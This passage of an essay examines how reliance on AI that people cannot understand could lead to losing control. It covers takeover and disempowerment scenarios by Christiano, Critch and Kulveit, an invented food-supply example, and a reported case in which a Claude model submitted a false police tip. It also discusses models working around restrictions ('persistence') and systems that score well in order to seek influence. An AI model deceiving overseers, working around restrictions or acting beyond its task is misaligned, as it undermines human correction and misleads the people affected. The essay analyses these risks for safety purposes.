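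The list of things the decision-maker does not understand may be the most useful part of the proposal. The decision-maker would have to write that nobody else understands much of what happens inside a large neural network either. Barrett and colleagues observe that an inability to understand a very advanced AI may itself be worth understanding. They are right, but a company that expected to earn billions from a model would be under pressure to write "does not matter" beside such items. Somebody independent would have to mark the test, and preferably question the decision-maker in person, since an AI could write the statement.

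### Explanations written by an AI

People can gain understanding from an explanation written by an AI, just as students do from a teacher's explanation. The test is whether they can use it. Suppose an AI monitor reports that a model refused a farmer's question because it mistook a pesticide for a weapon. An engineer who understands this can predict that the model will answer if the farmer names the crop and the pest, and she can test that prediction. If she can only repeat the report to a regulator, she is relaying it without understanding it.

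She should be careful about what she accepts as confirmation. In the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the explainer starts as a copy of the model it explains, so the two could share a blind spot. Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may well have found mistakes that people missed, but its agreement that the risk is low is weak evidence, because a misaligned model would presumably agree as well.

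An engineer might test one explanation in ten minutes, while an AI monitor can produce thousands in that time. Other AI systems would have to test nearly all of them, and people would have to trust those systems. Mathematicians can trust the proof checker Lean because people understand the small kernel that verifies its proofs, but nobody has written an equivalent for checking explanations of neural networks.

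## How dependence without understanding could become loss of control

People might live comfortably for decades while relying on machines that nobody can fully examine. Several AI researchers have written scenarios in which people eventually become unable to change this arrangement. Unlike Forster and Stross, these researchers meant to describe what could really happen, and they tried to give a cause for each step. Readers can therefore ask which steps depend on people losing understanding and which would happen anyway.

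### Getting what people can measure

In the first half of the catastrophe that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described in *What failure looks like* (2019), society slowly stops pursuing what people want, without any attack. Christiano thought a catastrophe would probably not begin with a powerful machine taking its makers by surprise.

Trial and error works best on goals that can be measured quickly. A campaign trying to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can test a thousand messages and keep the ones that work. But no quick test could show which messages help Bob decide whether Alice would build the kind of society he hopes for. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so easily measured goals would gain a growing advantage over goals that are hard to measure.

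People would therefore have machines pursue measurable stand-ins for what they care about, such as fewer complaints about the police instead of good policing. This would work until the machines found easier ways to improve the number, perhaps by hiding police failures or discouraging people from complaining. At first people would notice and correct the measure. But as the system grew more complicated, they would find it too hard to spot the next trick and would hand that job to other machines, which would also pursue something measurable. Christiano thought there might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer for a while, and any country that slowed down would fall behind.

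This part of the scenario depends on lost understanding, because people stay in charge only while somebody can detect each deception. In a comment under the essay, Christiano wrote that videos of this world would still look fine to the people rating them, and that seeing the problem would require facts "beyond human comprehension". He gave no example of such a fact, which would be hard to do if people couldn't comprehend it. His examples in the essay are more ordinary. A journalist could easily understand that the police were hiding their failures once somebody told her, so for a long time the problem might be that facts are concealed, not that people can't understand them.

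The second half of the scenario is more violent. Training keeps whatever scores well, which could be a system that pursues the intended goal or one that seeks influence and scores well in order to gain it. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He thought they would be hard to remove, because giving more power to systems that seem helpful also rewards merely seeming helpful.

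These systems would behave well as long as that served them. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might make some of them fail. Their failures would disrupt other systems, and people could not restore order without the machines. Christiano also imagined a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens.

Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that the slow middle period would be unstable. He argued that people would immediately use fairly trustworthy AI systems to build better ones and undo most of the manipulation, but that if they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano agreed that the slow period might be brief, and suggested that about a year might separate it from an open takeover. He thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

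### The production web

Andrew Critch, who also works on AI safety, put more weight on competition between companies. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) imagines software that recommends profitable decisions to managers. It works so well that managers let it run their staff directly, and companies that hold back begin to fail. Mostly automated companies in construction, property, materials and utilities then trade with one another, because they can make deals faster than companies that wait for a human. Critch calls this group the production web. Once its companies have robot factories, they no longer need anything from companies outside the group. Within a few years they have replaced nearly all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

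These companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to purely digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can persuade a court that consumers have suffered. Even worried board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone realises that the companies' aims don't include human survival, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to daily life for anyone to stop the companies. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

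Critch then varied the story. In one version, the banks automate too and regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend and why, but the outcome is the same. Countries with loose rules attract the companies and boom, so strict countries relax their rules or lose importance. Governments could shut down the production web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Critch compared the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up.

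The version with the reports suggests that competition and dependence could make the production web unstoppable even if regulators understood it fairly well. Better understanding would help mainly by warning people earlier. The companies' real aims are encoded in large, opaque networks that developers trained during the early boom. If directors could have read those aims at the start, they could have tried to agree on limits while the companies still needed human workers and suppliers, although each company would still have gained by breaking the agreement.

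The final step is the hardest to believe, because the companies' owners also need breathable air. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though companies profited from them. But those chemicals had substitutes, and a government could ban them without cutting off anyone's food.

### When states and markets no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control without deceptive machines or a sudden disaster. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need people to function. Employers need workers and have to pay them, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People also influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but this dependence protects them even when they do neither.

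If machines do the work, this protection disappears. Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A month-long general strike would cost it about 5% of a year's revenue. If machines take over most jobs and wage taxes fall to 6% of revenue, the same strike would cost it 0.5%. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil and can more easily neglect their citizens. A government with automated police would also not have to worry about officers refusing to fire on a crowd.

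Losses in one area would then speed up losses in others. Companies that no longer need workers could spend their profits on lobbying, and a culture increasingly produced by machines could make the change seem natural. Families and governments that expected machines to take the jobs might also invest less in education, which would make people less useful before the machines arrived. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, argued in an interview with Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that emerged because states needed educated and free citizens to compete. This probably oversimplifies the history, but states do have the incentive he describes.

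People could understand all of this and still lose their influence, much as the refugees in *Accelerando* can explain the economy that ruined them. Understanding matters more for finding a remedy, because a parliament that wanted to restore people's influence would have to know which laws would do it, and by then it might rely on AI systems to draft them.

### A food supply handed over in stages

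A made-up example shows how these causes could combine. Suppose a city of a million people buys most of its food from one supermarket group, and the group begins by using AI only to forecast demand. The software forecasts that the city will want 90,000 loaves on Thursday, and a buyer decides whether to order them. She can predict roughly what it will recommend and check the forecast against Thursday's sales. If the software fails, she can switch to last year's figures the next morning. She can reject its advice by making a phone call.

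A few years later the software places the orders itself and she approves them. When she had 400 orders to review in an eight-hour day, she could spend 72 seconds on each. With 4,000 she has about seven seconds, so she looks only for obvious mistakes. She can still check whether the shelves are full and how much food the shops throw away, but she often can't say why the software dropped one farm and chose another. The group could still switch the software off and get through a difficult week, because its warehouses hold ten days' food and enough experienced buyers remain to restart the old system in four days.

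Then farms, hauliers and warehouses begin to use AI agents of their own, which bargain with one another all day. Deliveries become so reliable that the group cuts its stock from ten days to two, and most of the old buyers retire. Managers can predict that there will be bread next week but not where it will come from. Full shelves don't show them how the agents would respond to a drought, and the trading system may behave in ways no one expects, as the stock market did in the flash crash. The agents can still be switched off, but restarting the chain by hand would now take three weeks. With only two days of stock, the city would be without most of its food for nineteen days.

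Nobody decided to give up the ability to refuse. Managers cut the stock to save money, and the buyers retired when they were old enough. If someone had compared the two days of stock with the three weeks needed for a restart, they would have seen the problem without understanding how the agents work. The group lost control both because lost understanding made the restart slow and because it had too little food in reserve.

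In the last stage, machines decide what the farms grow, lend them money and write the reports that food inspectors read. Residents can check little beyond whether they have eaten today. They can't repair the system, and they can refuse it only if they can buy food elsewhere. The machines may still feed them well for generations. But if a company offers to buy the farmland for data centres at three times its price as farmland, food prices will rise for a reason that residents can easily understand. They would need enough money or political influence to stop the sale, and a full explanation of the machines' reasoning would not give them either.

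### Controlling machines by their results

An optimist could reply that people control most things by their results. Diners don't need to know how a kitchen works, because they can taste the food, go to another restaurant or stay at home. Likewise, the city might judge its food supply by price and quality, keep several competing suppliers and switch off any that behaved badly. This reply holds as long as people can see the results, have real alternatives and can stop without serious harm.

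Results can mislead even when nobody falsifies them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI was distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. A company that judged its model by those ratings would therefore have encouraged riskier conversations. The paper also suggests that teams of people and AI assistants may compete with unaided people before fully autonomous agents do. If the teams that leave the most judgment to AI work fastest, economically important work could drift away from human values even while people are still formally doing it.

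Competing suppliers don't help if they all rely on the same model and fail together. Alternatives also decay when nobody uses them, as the buyers' skills did in the example.

Switching the machines off becomes harder as they take on more work. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to a hundred billion machine workers. He said people could not roll this back because they would have no other options and the machines could stop them. The lack of options alone would be enough to prevent it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could keep their formal authority but lose their real influence, if they also permanently lost any realistic way to restore it. Backup systems and people who remember how to do the work would help preserve a way back. The city could keep three weeks of food in reserve and pay some buyers to practise, although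 a competitor that did neither would be cheaper.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

People sometimes learn very late what a machine has done. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On one of the pages, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form and claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched the description.

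Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic had not told it to avoid filling in forms. The company discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had gone to spam and never reached the homicide detectives, so the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them.

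This case is weak evidence for the scenarios. The harm was small, and anyone who read the form could understand what the model had done. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic stopped the automated testing once it found the tip. Stopping was easy because nobody depended on the tests.

But the case is evidence against the idea that people will promptly notice bad results. Anthropic had the records and good reason to look for such behaviour, yet still took ten weeks to find it. The police's filter worked, but it worked silently, so they learned nothing from it. If a false report about grain stocks went unnoticed for that long, the city in the example would run out of food before anyone found the mistake.

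Anthropic said that most of the behaviour it disclosed with this case was "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction when it can't complete a task. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that the company was changing its training to reduce this. Persistence is more worrying than the tip, because control by off switch depends on the machine accepting being stopped.

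### Institutions that cannot examine the advice they follow

In *Automation Without Understanding*, the mathematician Jun-Yong Park (2026) worries about institutions that start to rely on such systems for serious decisions. Park writes that a model may be right often enough to become indispensable in military logistics, finance or critical infrastructure even though nobody can fully examine its reasoning. When it recommends something drastic, somebody should be able to ask what it was optimising, what evidence it left out and whether it answered the right question.

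Park argues that a country cannot produce people with these skills on demand, because training them takes years. He reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year, that Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half, and that Chicago announced a 30% reduction. He blames a combination of budget cuts, restructuring and the belief that machines can do the mathematics instead. These cuts show that expertise can shrink just as people need more of it, though mathematicians may not be the experts a hospital or an army would miss most.

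His most practical proposal is that AI systems should state the claims behind important decisions in a form that a separate program can check. In the food example, the agents might have to prove that their plan leaves every warehouse with at least ten days' stock. Managers could then trust the arithmetic without following the plan, but they would still have to choose the right number of days and make sure that the grain in the records was in the warehouse. Park acknowledges this limit. He also describes an automated attempt to write the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in Lean. The attempt filled gaps with placeholders that passed the software's checks but proved nothing, and it took people who knew the mathematics to notice.

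### What the critics say

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, doubted that gradual disempowerment would affect everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he accepted that people might stop earning wages, but some would still own companies, land and machines. Income would go to those owners, AI systems could invest it for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. He expected power to become concentrated among a few people. Trustworthy AI systems would also warn presidents and chief executives who were about to lose control. He guessed that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

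This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it gives little reason to think that people who own nothing would keep it. It also holds only if owners can tell whether their AI advisers are honest. Christiano imagined investors whose advisers manipulate them into believing their money is having an effect. Davidson himself found the argument for loss of control more persuasive when he tried to improve it. In his version, people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger, and the sensible minority who want the truth gradually lose influence.

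He also thought people could deal with a gradual problem as it appeared, with help from AI. That is plausible if the problem is visible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect small losses of control until they had already given up their authority. It also notes that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that defines it clearly. Without one, two people observing the same army could disagree about whether its officers were still in charge.

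*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, answers that humans will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Humans may well keep the right to vote, but a vote has an effect only if the state carries out the result. Kulveit and colleagues worry that states will have less reason to do so.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that these scenarios leave out politics. He argues that their feedback loops only ever make things worse because they assume people would do nothing as they lost influence. As examples of resistance, he gives the Luddites, who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and creative workers who have gone on strike over AI. He also expects countries to differ. The European Union might cushion the loss of jobs, and China's government could control how companies use AI. Global and permanent disempowerment therefore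 seems unlikely to him, but he thinks that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious conflict.

Jedlička is right that people would resist, and his argument makes a smooth decline much harder to believe. It is less useful for predicting who would win. American screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023 because studios still needed writers, but a strike by people nobody needs would not put the same pressure on employers. The Luddites, whose skills the new machines were replacing, lost. People would have the best chance if they resisted early, which again depends on recognising the problem in time.

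### Evidence that could settle the question

Christiano admitted that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely. The scenarios cannot show how likely a loss of control is, but they suggest what to measure. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) predicts that in organisations that make AI easy to deploy without protecting human authority, machines will start a growing share of decisions and people will intervene less and less.

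A fall in the number of human interventions is hard to interpret, however. If the supermarket's reviewer rejected one order in fifty last year and one in a thousand this year, the software may have improved or she may have stopped looking. Her employer could find out by planting a hundred bad orders among the real ones. If she caught ninety, her review would still be stopping most bad orders, but if she caught five, it would be little more than a formality.

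Employment figures are ambiguous in the same way. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) finds that companies are adopting AI quickly, but finds no support for the simple claim that human work is disappearing. People's work is shifting towards supervising the machines, exercising judgment and overriding them. So far, this is evidence against the scenarios in which nobody needs people, but it would be much weaker evidence if most of those supervisors failed the planted-error test.

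Trying to take work back from AI would give the most direct evidence of whether people can still do without it. The supermarket group could run one district without its AI agents for a week each year. If the shelves stayed reasonably full, that would be good evidence that the city could still stop using the agents. If the managers wanted to hold the exercise but cancelled it every year because they could not risk shortages, they would already have lost most of their freedom to stop, even if the agents were feeding everyone well.
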